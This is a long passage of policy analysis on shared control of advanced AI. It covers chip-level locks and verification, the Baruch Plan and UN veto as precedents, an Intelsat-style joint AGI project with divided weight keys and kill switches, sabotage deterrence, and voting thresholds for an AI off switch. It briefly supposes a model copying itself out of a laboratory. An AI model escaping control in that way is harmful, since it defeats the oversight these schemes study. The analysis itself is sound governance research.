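An appendix to Aarne and Petrie models this choice. Two rival states have an agreement, and keeping it is worth 1 to each. If one cheats, the other drops out as soon as it finds out, and they race to build the most powerful AI. Winning the race is worth more than 1. Losing is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that harms both sides. The expected value of cheating first is therefore:

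value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance that the first to cheat wins

The agreement is stable as long as this comes to less than 1. In the main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, which gives 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 before multiplying by the chance of winning. Cheating is worthwhile only if that chance is above 1 ÷ 1.35, or about 74%. The main text of the report rounds this to 75%, but the agreement is not quite stable at that value, since 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 is about 1.01.

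The 10% comes partly from a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. Aarne and Petrie raise the survey's figure because an uncoordinated race should be more dangerous than average, and because lesser disasters, such as a great-power war, also count. But the model depends on what governments believe, and their leaders may not share the median researcher's estimate.

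The value of 1.5 is even less certain. It is a compromise between a state that hardly cares about gaining more than it has and one that values every additional resource equally. For the second kind of state, winning would be worth an estimated 2 to 10. Raising only this value from 1.5 to 2 makes a big difference.

| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Cheating pays if the first to cheat has a better chance of winning than |
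|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

In the second row, a state with a 60% chance of winning should already cheat. The third row shows that a greater fear of catastrophe can offset greater ambition, as the paper notes.

They also admit that a state would probably rather lose to a human rival than see both countries destroyed. If losing is worth 0.3 and the other numbers in the first row stay the same, the threshold drops from 74% to about 68%. One of their errors has the opposite effect. They write that cheating is never worthwhile once the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1 divided by the value of winning, but their own formula gives 1 minus that fraction. If winning is worth 1.5, the risk therefore has to exceed only one-third, not two-thirds.

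The model is best read as an argument for catching cheats quickly, because states can reduce the head start a cheat would get, even though they will never agree on the value of world dominance.

### Checking without locking

Because they are concerned about head starts, Aarne and Petrie think states might have a more stable agreement if the chips only verified what their owners were doing and didn't enforce any rules.

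Under such an agreement, a state that caught its rival cheating could lift its own limits the same day, because nothing in its chips would prevent it. The cheater's chance of winning would then stay near 50%. Even if winning is worth 2, cheating at a 10% risk of catastrophe has an expected value of 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9, so the agreement is stable. With enforced rules, the other state's chips would stay restricted while the cheater pulled ahead. If that raised the cheater's chance of winning to 80%, cheating would be worthwhile even if winning were worth only 1.5.

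The objection is that an agreement that is easy to leave can collapse suddenly. Both sides would own enormous numbers of unlocked chips and could immediately turn them to the most dangerous projects. Aarne and Petrie accept this. They think enforced rules would be better if a few hours of cheating could bring a catastrophe or a decisive advantage, but in 2025 they did not find that plausible.

The argument for preferring verification seems right for two well-matched rivals who can monitor each other closely, but it largely gives up on a shared off switch. Under a verification agreement, each state can halt AI at home and threaten to retaliate abroad, but no state holds a key to another's chips. This avoids the escaped-signatory problem because states no longer jointly sign the chips' rules. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) had presented the chips as a way to achieve "genuinely multilateral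 control" of advanced AI, so the preference for verification is a considerable retreat from that goal.

### Who makes the lock

Every state has to trust that the chips do what their designers say, whether the chips enforce rules or only report. Publishing the design helps, but a published design can still hide a weakness, and a factory can build something different. The National Security Agency has long been suspected of planting weaknesses in American encryption standards, and a flaw in a physical enclosure could be harder to spot than one in a published standard.

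Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body monitor the chip factories. Each bloc could keep a representative on site, other parties would test the finished chips, and customers would receive a random assortment so that nobody could arrange to buy a compromised batch. Inspectors would take apart perhaps one chip in every thousand. They would have about a 63% chance of picking at least one compromised chip if 1,000 had been slipped into production, and over 99% if there were 5,000, but only a one in a thousand chance if there were just one. Sampling therefore protects well against someone who wants a secret data centre, which takes many chips, but very poorly against someone who wants to steal a model, which may take only one.

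If two blocs trusted each other too little to share a design, each could build its own guarantee processor, and every AI chip could contain both. The device would lock down whenever their outputs differed. Neither bloc could then cheat through its own processor, but either could disable the other's chips by building a processor that gave wrong answers on command, even if the signing rules required both blocs to agree to a shutdown. Petrie and Aarne mention a version with three processors from different makers, in which the device follows any two that agree. One sabotaged processor could not shut down that device, but the states would need a third manufacturer that both blocs trusted to act independently.

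Some researchers are trying to do without a shared processor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The device is still a concept, but it would use parts already on sale, such as passive splitters for optical cables. By the paper's estimate, ordinary hardware could handle the output of 100,000 AI chips.

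### How far the hardware had come by late 2026

The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) said that a consolidated research effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) relays a forecast of around 18 months of concerted work, so the estimate had not shortened after a year. One early FlexHEG prototype measured a chip's power use, which can help show what kind of job the chip is running, but this is still far from a processor that enforces rules signed by several governments.

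*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review from April 2026, reports that nobody had built a prototype in which several signatories approve a training run. It lists as open questions how to manage the keys, what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond, and how to choose the signatories. These are mostly political choices, and better chip design can't settle them. The review also describes a substantial but narrowing gap between today's commercial security features and hardware that could withstand a hostile state.

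Replacing the world's chips would take longer still. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all the leading designs, and that older chips would stay useful for advanced AI for roughly three or four more. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if manufacturers had started in January 2027, the locked chips would have replaced the older ones between late 2030 and late 2034. Adding parts to existing machines could be faster, perhaps two to four years, but less secure. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees.

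The tools in use are much simpler, and the manufacturer runs them. On November 30, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, which verifies which chips a company has and where they are. It covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The US Commerce Department can use the results in its audits, but no other government shares control of the tool.

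The Chip Security Act, which would make chipmakers track where their advanced processors are, was still a proposal in early December. It would let officials locate a smuggled chip but not turn it off. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that several lawmakers wanted to attach the act and related bills to the annual defence bill. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the act, plans to go further next year with a bill requiring licences for advanced processors, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Each chip would have to check its licence before connecting. If the US government alone issued those licences, it would hold the only key to the first widely used lock on AI chips. Other countries would then have to persuade Washington to add their keys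 to a system that already worked without them.

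## A monopoly held in common: the Baruch Plan and proposals for a joint AI project

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to hand that monopoly to an international body. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the offer on June 14. The commission's twelve members were the eleven countries then on the Security Council and Canada.

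### The proposed authority

Baruch's speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and inspect and license all the others. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, and only it could research atomic explosives. Baruch wanted it to know more about atomic energy than any government did, because otherwise it might not recognise misuse.

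This would make inspection much easier. If only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, inspectors who found one in national hands would not have to work out what it was for. Baruch also wanted to spread the plants and stockpiles around the world, presumably so that no country could seize them all. He estimated that a country might need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but only twelve months if it seized an Authority plant.

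The plan would have replaced a national monopoly with an international one, so a great deal depended on who controlled the Authority. Baruch said its staff should be competent and as international as possible, but he did not say how it would make decisions.

### Who gives way first

Baruch put American disarmament near the end of the process. Other countries would first have to agree on a system of control, put it into effective operation and settle the punishments for breaking the rules. The United States would then stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had. The charter would set out the stages, but Baruch gave no dates and did not say who would decide whether the controls were working.

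One of the Authority's first jobs would have been to survey the world's uranium, so the Soviet Union would probably have had to show foreigners where its uranium was while the United States was still making bombs. If the plan had then collapsed, the United States would have kept its bombs and learned a lot about Soviet mines.

On June 19 the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. A convention would ban the production and use of atomic weapons. Countries would destroy their stocks within three months of ratifying it and could work out a full system of control afterwards. If this scheme had collapsed, the United States would have lost its bombs and had no reliable way to tell whether anyone else was building them, though it would still have known how to make more.

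Gromyko defended his order at a meeting in February 1947, transcribed in the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947). He said that the American plan sought a monopoly for one country, and that some people wanted to keep making bombs as a "lever for political pressure" until everyone accepted the plan. The American delegate, Warren Austin, replied with the commission's findings that making nuclear fuel for peaceful use and making it for bombs are the same process until a very late stage, so a ban without inspection would not protect countries that kept their word.

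Baruch and Gromyko each had a valid objection to the other's proposal. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would have held most of the power during the transition, since it alone would have had bombs and could have left the agreement and kept them. Gromyko's plan would have removed that advantage before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. The two countries might have traded smaller steps, with the United States giving up some bombs each time inspectors gained access to more sites. But each side would still have had to believe that the other would take the next step.

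### Punishment without a veto

The other dispute was over the veto. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a country only if all five permanent members agreed: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Any one of them could therefore build a bomb illegally and veto its own punishment. Baruch insisted that there "must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He thought a violation could lead to a bomb too quickly for long discussions.

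Gromyko agreed that countries should punish violators. He even accepted that inspectors could take some decisions by majority vote. But he said that sanctions required the unanimity of the great powers, and that abandoning it would mean assuming from the start that those powers were the likely cheats. (Baruch was assuming exactly that, and sensibly, since they were the countries most able to build a bomb.)

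Gromyko had reason to fear that a hostile majority would rule the Soviet Union, though he did not say so explicitly. The Council had eleven members and needed seven votes to act. Without the veto, it would have taken five members (11 − 7 + 1) to block a punishment, and the Soviet Union could count on only two, itself and Poland. The other nine could have found it guilty of a violation and imposed sanctions whether or not it had cheated.

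A possible compromise is to take the vote away only from the accused country. It could then no longer veto its own punishment, but its allies still could. In 1946 Britain could have protected the United States, while the Soviet Union had no close ally among the permanent members.

A vote also might not have achieved much. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates applauded Baruch's speech and then privately criticised the veto clause as "unrealistic". If the Soviet Union had seized an atomic plant and refused to give it back, forcing it to do so might have meant another world war, whatever the Council decided. One attraction of locks on AI chips is that a chip stops when its licence expires, without anyone having to send an army.

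### The vote

On December 20 the commission approved the American plan in principle by ten votes to none. Poland abstained, and Gromyko withdrew from the discussion, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved* (1946). Ten days later the commission adopted the full report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946), a cable sent that evening. The report recommended that no country be able to veto a punishment, which *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) called a "crucial recommendation".

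But the commission could only make recommendations. Its report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had the veto that Baruch wanted to limit. No majority could make the Soviet government sign a treaty. By early 1947 the plan had no prospect of adoption, according to the Department of Energy's *International Control*, and both countries continued their weapons programmes.

A better voting rule might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Instead of sharing the American monopoly, the Soviet Union could build its own bomb, and it tested one in 1949.

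### What the Security Council veto controls

The veto that Gromyko defended is still in the Charter. The Council now has fifteen members, and a decision on a matter of substance needs nine votes in favor, with no permanent member voting against. Any permanent member can therefore block a decision alone. Seven of the ten elected members could also block one by refusing to support it, but even all ten cannot make the Council act if one permanent member objects.

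A veto in the UN Security Council can block only the Council's own actions. Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022, and the next day vetoed a resolution demanding that it withdraw. The other members could not veto the invasion because it had not required a vote. The five permanent members can use the veto to protect themselves from collective action, but the Council gives other countries hardly any control over what those five do on their own.

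If the Council could order a halt to AI, the United States and China could each keep their own laboratories running by vetoing the order. Brazil has no veto, so it would need a permanent member to block the order for it. If AI systems instead needed the Council's permission every month to keep running, any of the five permanent members could shut down every country's laboratories, including Brazil's, by voting no.

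### Intelsat's weighted votes

Some researchers think a better model for AI is Intelsat, an international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains how the United States shared a technology it could have developed alone.

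The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries set up Intelsat in 1964. Members' votes depended on how much they were expected to use the system, which gave the United States 60.1% at first. New members would reduce everyone's share, but the agreement guaranteed that the American share would never fall below 50.5%. (Forethought explains this floor by a 17% cap on new members' votes, but diluting 60.1% by 17% gives 49.9%, so one of the figures is probably slightly off.)

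The United States could therefore block anything. For fourteen kinds of important decision, though, it needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could block these decisions if they voted together. On budgets, contracts, launches and satellites, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. The United States could then go ahead with the support of Canada, Japan and Australia alone, so the Europeans could only delay these decisions.

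In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. The United States had also promised to renegotiate, and the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the US share at 40%. By then the United States had the kind of satellite it wanted, and the network covered the world.

### Intelsat for AGI

A follow-up, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), applies the model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. It is a work in progress, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong, but it is unusually specific about votes and keys.

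The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four matter to the supply of advanced chips. China could join later. The project would hire one or more AI companies to do the work. Members would promise not to train any model using more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval.

Votes would follow ownership, though only countries could vote. The United States would own 52% and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that had agreed not to train such models themselves, and other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

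| Action | Consents needed | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision | A majority of votes | The United States alone |
| Major decision, such as releasing a model | Two-thirds of votes and six of the nine founders | The United States alone, or any four founders |
| Decrypting the model's weights | Six of the nine founders | Any four founders |
| Using a kill switch | Not specified | Not specified |

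Requiring six founders to agree protects the allies more than requiring two-thirds of the votes does. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the last 23% would have no votes until sold, or if companies bought all of it, because companies cannot vote. Unless the total includes those shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and would meet the two-thirds requirement by itself. It would still need five other founders, so Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could together stop it from releasing a model.

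The draft treaty at the end of the proposal leaves out the founders' requirement, so decisions need only two-thirds of the votes. This is probably an oversight, but it might let the United States make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty.

The list of major decisions also leaves the United States with a lot of halting power. Deploying a model is on the list, but pausing a training run and approving another member's run are not. If both are ordinary decisions, the United States could refuse permission to a Japanese laboratory and continue the joint project over Japan's objections. Enforcing the agreement is on the list, so the United States could veto a finding against itself, which Baruch had wanted to rule out in 1946.

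This imbalance is largely deliberate. Forethought says in the introduction to its papers on the subject that the plan gives other countries influence over relatively few decisions and lets the United States "call the shots day to day". The United States might never sign an arrangement that gave it much less. The American veto in the proposed Multilateral Force had a similar purpose, but Intelsat for AGI would at least give the allies a share of the profits and some physical means of resisting.

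### Dividing the weights and the switches

The proposal includes those physical means because the United States might ignore the votes. Half of the project's data centres would be on US territory, and the United States could take them over once they had produced AGI. Forethought therefore proposes encrypting the model's weights, if technically feasible, and giving each founder part of the decryption key. With a method such as Shamir's secret sharing, decryption could require six of the nine parts.

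The United States then could not decrypt the stored weights alone. But any six of the other eight founders could decrypt them without the United States, even though it could veto the same release in a vote. Requiring the American part of the key would fix this mismatch, but the other founders could then never recover the model if the United States lost its part or refused to provide it.

A more serious limit is that the chips running a model need its weights in usable form. Someone who controls the data centre might be able to copy them then, after which the founders' parts would protect nothing. Divided custody would be most useful for a model that the project had finished training and put in storage. It would be much weaker for one that thousands of engineers and customers used every day, unless the chips kept the weights secret from the data centre's operators.

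The leaders of all nine founding countries would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. If one leader could use them alone, New Zealand could stop the whole project, which would make the 52% American vote much less valuable. If several had to agree, the United States might have time to cut the cables. It would also have its own guards outside half the buildings, much as Italy and Turkey guarded the American warheads on their soil.

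Forethought doubts that the United States would accept such switches and suggests instead that each founder own a fraction of the chips and be able to destroy its share at any time. Destroying the Dutch chips would slow the project without stopping it, so the Netherlands would have a costly way to protest but no veto. The draft treaty includes neither kind of switch, nor the divided weights.

The timing raises the same problem as in 1946. The founders would renegotiate five years after they developed AGI, or in 2045 if that came first, and the United States would keep its 52% until then. At Intelsat, the allies could reasonably expect to be stronger by the second negotiation because their own technology was improving. With AGI, the country that controlled the project might be so far ahead after five years that it had no reason to concede anything. Forethought acknowledges that the United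 States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance is growing.

### A project without the United States or China

Countries that don't want to depend on American goodwill could build their own project. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues proposed a partnership of "bridge powers" in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo published by an Oxford research initiative in November 2025. Bridge powers are countries with substantial AI talent and computing power, but too little to compete alone. By the memo's figures, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%.

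The memo warns that countries relying on foreign models could lose access to them. Seven months later, the American order against Anthropic cut off users abroad. A jointly owned model would have reduced the harm to those users, but it would not have given them a say in the order.

The blueprint leaves most questions about keys open. It does not list the members, give voting shares, say who could block a decision or propose dividing the weights. It calls for quick decisions, managers with considerable independence under the oversight of member governments, and costs and benefits that reflect each country's contribution. It also warns against slow decision-making by consensus. This caution is understandable in a project trying to catch up, but members would still have to decide whether one of them could stop a training run it considered dangerous.

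By the memo's own account, the partnership would also depend on American chips. If Washington refused to sell them, the partnership could keep using the chips it had but would struggle to stay near the frontier. If it succeeded, one more developer would have to agree before the world could halt AI. The project would therefore do more to reduce dependence on a sole holder of power than to make a worldwide halt easier.

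In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes using access to chips to encourage countries to join an international regime. An international agency would certify each country's AI regulation, and uncertified countries could not import the most advanced chips. The United States and its allies could carry out the largest training runs together. Whoever controlled certification could slow a country's AI development by cutting off its future chip supplies, although the chips it already owned would keep working.

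### Sabotage as a veto

Countries may be able to block one another's AI projects without any of these agreements. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the leading powers can already do so. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

Suppose the United States begins a project that it expects to produce superintelligence. China has reason to fear that the United States might use the superintelligence to dominate China, or might lose control of it. So China could hack the project to spoil the training run and, if that failed, attack the data centres. If American leaders expect this, they may decide not to start. China could face the same threat from the United States.

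This amounts to a veto by threat. In threshold terms, one capable rival is enough to halt a project without anyone else's consent. But the target has no obligation to stop, and it can repair the damage and try again. A country without strong cyber forces or long-range missiles has no veto, however much it stands to lose.

The threat works only if rivals can tell when to carry it out. A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, but a dangerous training run may look much like an ordinary commercial one, and a breakthrough could come from a better algorithm, which satellites can't detect. China might miss the project that mattered or attack a harmless one. The two countries would also need a shared idea of what counts as a bid for dominance, which is hard to define when progress usually comes in many small steps.

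Sabotage might not work for long, either. A company could keep copies of its weights in several places, spread its training across many sites or move its data centers underground. Small attacks might delay it by only weeks, while an attack big enough to stop it could start a war between nuclear powers. American leaders might therefore doubt that China would launch such an attack. Mutual assured destruction relies on a threat to retaliate after an attack, whereas sabotage would require a country to strike first, over something the other side had not yet built.

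Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest ways to make the threat of sabotage less dangerous, such as agreeing on how it would escalate, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections. These would help, but rivals who could agree on inspections and on which kinds of project each would attack would already have much of a treaty. Sabotage would then be the penalty for breaking it, and each side would decide for itself when the other deserved it.

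Threats of this kind could also help to create a joint project. Forethought lists cyberattacks and strikes on data centres among the threats some countries could make if the United States tried to build AGI alone. It suggests the threats might not need to be very credible, because the allies would be asking for so little. But a government just threatened with strikes on its data centres might be less willing to put half of the next ones abroad.

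## What the cases share, where they differ, and how many holders should agree

All but one of the arrangements in this table depend on somebody's consent, and they differ in what happens when that consent isn't given. The exception is a country that threatens to sabotage a rival's data centres, since it needs nobody's permission. The last three rows are proposals.

| Case | Act that needs consent | Threshold | Without agreement | Who can get round the rule | Recorded failure |
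|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman missiles | Immediate launch | 2 of 5 launch centres | No launch | One centre, after a delay, if no other inhibits it | One centre lost contact with fifty missiles in 2010 |
| Jupiter missiles | Launch | Both states | No launch | Host troops who overpowered the American officer | Officials found in 1962 that the lock was a weak obstacle |
| Internet root key | Signing | 3 of 7 officers at a site | Signatures expire and names stop working for some users | ICANN, which holds the safes | A jammed safe delayed signing by three days in 2020 |
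| IACR election | Decrypting the result | 3 of 3 trustees | No result | Nobody | One trustee lost his key in 2025 |
| Ronin bridge | Withdrawing money | 5 of 9 validators | Money stays put | An intruder in Sky Mavis's systems | Thieves took about $622 million in 2022 |
| British smart meters | Disconnecting a home | The supplier and the DCC | Power stays on | Whoever writes the meter's software | A feared one is a hidden shut-off date in the software |
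| UN Security Council | Collective action | 9 of 15, with no permanent member against | No collective action | A state strong enough to act alone | Russia vetoed a resolution on its own invasion in 2022 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ordering a shutdown | 1 official | The system keeps running | A company willing to pay the fines | Not in force |
| Buterin's pause | Running AI chips for another week | 3 of 3 bodies | The chips stop | Owners of chips without the lock | Never built |
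| FlexHEG | Changing the chips' rules | Every approver | The old rules expire and the chips lock down, unless enough approvers extend them | A state that secretly breaks the lock | Never built |

Different thresholds would have saved the IACR's election and stopped the Ronin thief, but they would not have fixed the Jupiter lock or opened the jammed safe. Even with a sound lock and separate holders, someone has to decide how many holders must agree, and nuclear weapons are a poor guide to that decision.

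### When neither default is safe

Nuclear keys guard a rare and enormously destructive act. If the officers can't agree in peacetime, the missile stays in its silo and no harm is done. The Air Force does worry about failing to launch when the president orders it, but not launching has been right on nearly every day since 1945. Most of the wallets are similar, because a delayed payment does much less harm than a theft that can't be reversed.

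An AI off switch has no such safe position. If the systems keep running when they should stop, agents may go on attacking a power grid, or a laboratory may finish training something that nobody can control. A mistaken shutdown may deprive hospitals and other power grids of software they rely on. The kill switch bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would direct the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability. It also suggests moving dependent services to a backup or to an earlier version of the model.

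A backup would make halting less harmful, though an earlier version of the system may share the fault that caused the alarm. Without a good backup, requiring more signatures for a halt makes unneeded halts rarer but missed halts more common, so the system is no safer overall.

### The most alarmed holder and the least alarmed

Suppose twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, and the twentieth goes ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the *unilateralist's curse*. All twenty may want what is best for everyone, but if any one of them can act alone, the country with the most optimistic estimate of the benefits decides for all. The more countries there are, the more likely it is that at least one estimate is far too optimistic.

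In their model, each agent's estimate is the true value of the act plus a random error. If the act's harm equals one standard deviation of that error, an agent judging alone would mistake it for a good idea about 16% of the time. If five agents judge independently and any of them can go ahead, the chance that somebody does is 58%. That chance falls to about 3% with a majority vote, and to about 1% if they pool their evidence into one estimate.

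The same thing happens in reverse when any one agent can block an act. In Norse mythology, the goddess Hel promises to release the dead god Baldr if everything weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so he stays in the underworld. Bostrom and colleagues also give the Security Council veto as an example, though they accept that some vetoes reflect national interests rather than a different view of the common good.

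An off switch can suffer from either version. Under halt by command, there will be too many halts if one holder is enough, because the most alarmed holder decides, and too few if all must agree, because the least alarmed does. Aarne and Petrie add that as the set of approvers grows, its most risk-tolerant member will generally be more tolerant. So adding a sixth or seventh government to a unanimous system makes it slower to respond to a danger, even though the addition seems to make it fairer.

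A holder who can act alone could partly correct for this by asking why nobody else has acted. If five agencies have had the chance to halt an AI model and only Brussels wants to, that is evidence that Brussels has overestimated the danger. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, two agents should each act only if the estimated benefit exceeds about half a standard deviation, and four agents only if it exceeds one. The agents don't need to talk to each other, but they do need to know roughly how many of them there are. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do this calculation in practice, and suggest simpler rules, such as deferring to existing law or to a majority vote.

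A reasonable objection to this deference is that it might have prevented some good unilateral acts. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American history of the Vietnam War, though most of the people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that, judging by history, it is not at all clear that more conformity would have done good. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this concession. But Ellsberg's leak only gave people information and did not let him shut anything down, so for an off switch, the objection supports letting a lone holder publish a warning, or perhaps order a brief halt, more than it supports a permanent veto.

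### Paying for every signature

The unilateralist's curse arises even when every key-holder is altruistic. Self-interested key-holders cause another problem, which Heller (1998), in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, calls an *anticommons*. When too many owners can each exclude others from a resource, people tend to use it too little. His standard example is the Moscow storefronts that stood empty after the end of communism.

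Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, model this with a car park. One person sells green permits, another sells red ones, and a driver needs both. Suppose that 120 drivers would park if it were free, and that each 10-cent increase in price deters one driver, so that nobody parks at $12.

- With one owner, the most profitable price is $6. Sixty people park and the owner earns $360.
- With two sellers who set prices separately, each charges $4. A driver pays $8, forty people park, and the sellers earn $320 between them.
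- With five colours of permit, each costs $2. A driver pays $10, only twenty people park, and the five sellers earn $200 between them.

Each seller ignores that raising its own price also loses customers for the others. As a result, fewer cars park and the sellers together make less money than a single profit-seeking owner would. With n sellers, the number of cars is 1/(n + 1) of the number that would park for free, so it approaches zero as sellers are added.

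The three signers in Buterin's pause are like sellers of permits. Much of the world's computing could stop because the combined price of their signatures was too high, even if none of them thought AI was dangerous. *Fragmentation in Property*, a working paper on the same subject, finds that the waste also grows with how much the pieces depend on each other. Signatures are an extreme case, since any two are worthless without the third.

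The anticommons would cut the wrong uses of AI, though someone who thinks the world has far too much AI might welcome some underuse. A rich laboratory with a dangerous model could pay all three bodies, and a hospital might not be able to. Aarne and Petrie mention a better defence of this bargaining power, which is that a group of approvers could use it to make the others share the benefits of AI more fairly or accept more safety. That might happen, but nothing in the mechanism makes approvers more likely to demand safety than money.

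The halt itself can also be used too little. If stopping AI by command requires every holder's consent, each can ask for a concession before agreeing. Buchanan and Yoon note that contracts between the parties could in principle fix this problem. Agreeing on a contract would be less difficult for three or five governments than for a thousand landowners, but in an emergency there may be no time to negotiate one.

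### Five holders and one alarm

An example with invented numbers helps show how much the threshold matters. Suppose five holders share an off switch that works when enough of them order a halt. An alarm comes in, perhaps a report that a model has copied itself out of a laboratory, and each holder decides independently whether to order a halt. Each does so 10% of the time when the alarm is false and 80% of the time when the danger is real.

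When one holder is enough, the probability that all five judge a false alarm correctly and no halt occurs is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A false alarm therefore causes a wrongful halt 41% of the time. When three must agree, there are ten possible groups of three, so the probability that exactly three holders are wrong is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%. Adding the chances that four or five are wrong brings the probability of a wrongful halt to 0.86%.

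| Holders who must order the halt | Wrongful halt after a false alarm | Halt when the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 99.97% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 99.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 94.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 73.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 32.8% |

Requiring all five holders to agree to a halt works very badly here. It nearly eliminates wrongful halts, but those were already rare when three had to agree, and it misses two out of three real dangers. Under halt by lapse, the figures apply in reverse order. If all five must renew permission, any one of them can cause a halt by refusing, so that rule belongs in the first row.

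These odds also cover only a single alarm, but an off switch will be in place for years. After ten false alarms, the chance of at least one wrongful halt is 99.5% if any one holder can halt the AI, and about 8% if three must agree.

The choice between two and three holders is closer. Lowering the threshold from three to two raises the rate of wrongful halts by 7.3 percentage points and the share of real dangers caught by 5.1 points. If half of all alarms are real, two is better if missing a real danger is at least 1.4 times as bad as a wrongful halt. Lowering the threshold to one is worthwhile only if missing a real danger is at least about 51 times as bad. If only one alarm in a hundred is real, those ratios rise to about 140 and 5,100, because nearly every halt would then be a mistake.

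Disagreements about the threshold may therefore come from disagreements about AI, which no voting rule can settle. Barnett and Scher, who think uncontrolled AI could cause human extinction, would presumably accept many needless halts to avoid missing one that was needed. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the bill was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve emergencies. On his view, false alarms and abuses would be common and real rescues rare, so he should want a high threshold if there has to be a switch.

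Adding holders can reduce both errors if the threshold stays at a majority. With 2-of-3, the wrongful halt rate is 2.8% and the system catches 89.6% of real dangers. With 4-of-7, the figures are 0.27% and 96.7%. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about groups whose members are each right more often than not, and it depends on the members making their mistakes independently.

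### Holders who make the same mistake

Real governments would probably get much of their information about an alarm from the same few sources. Suppose that half the time all five follow one adviser, who is as reliable as each of them, and the rest of the time they judge independently. Each cell gives the chance of a wrongful halt, then the chance of a needed one.

| Holders who must agree | Always independent | One adviser half the time | One adviser every time |
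|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% / 99.97% | 25% / 90% | 10% / 80% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% / 94.2% | 5.4% / 87.1% | 10% / 80% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% / 32.8% | 5.0% / 56.4% | 10% / 80% |

In the last column the threshold makes no difference, because the holders effectively act as one. The middle column is more worrying, since it is probably closer to real life and looks more like a working system. Raising the threshold from three to five there would barely reduce wrongful halts (from 5.4% to 5.0%), and the holders would miss many more real dangers. Wrongful halts barely fall because extra signatures protect against mistakes that holders make individually, and most of the remaining mistakes are shared.

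The holders can still talk to each other. In the model of the unilateralist's curse, pooling evidence worked better than voting, because each agent had seen something different. Five governments that compare results from separate investigations will probably do better than five that keep quiet. The problem arises when all five rely on the same report. A sensible precaution would be for each holder to write down a provisional judgement before the discussion starts, so that a confident adviser can't persuade all five before any of them has thought about it.

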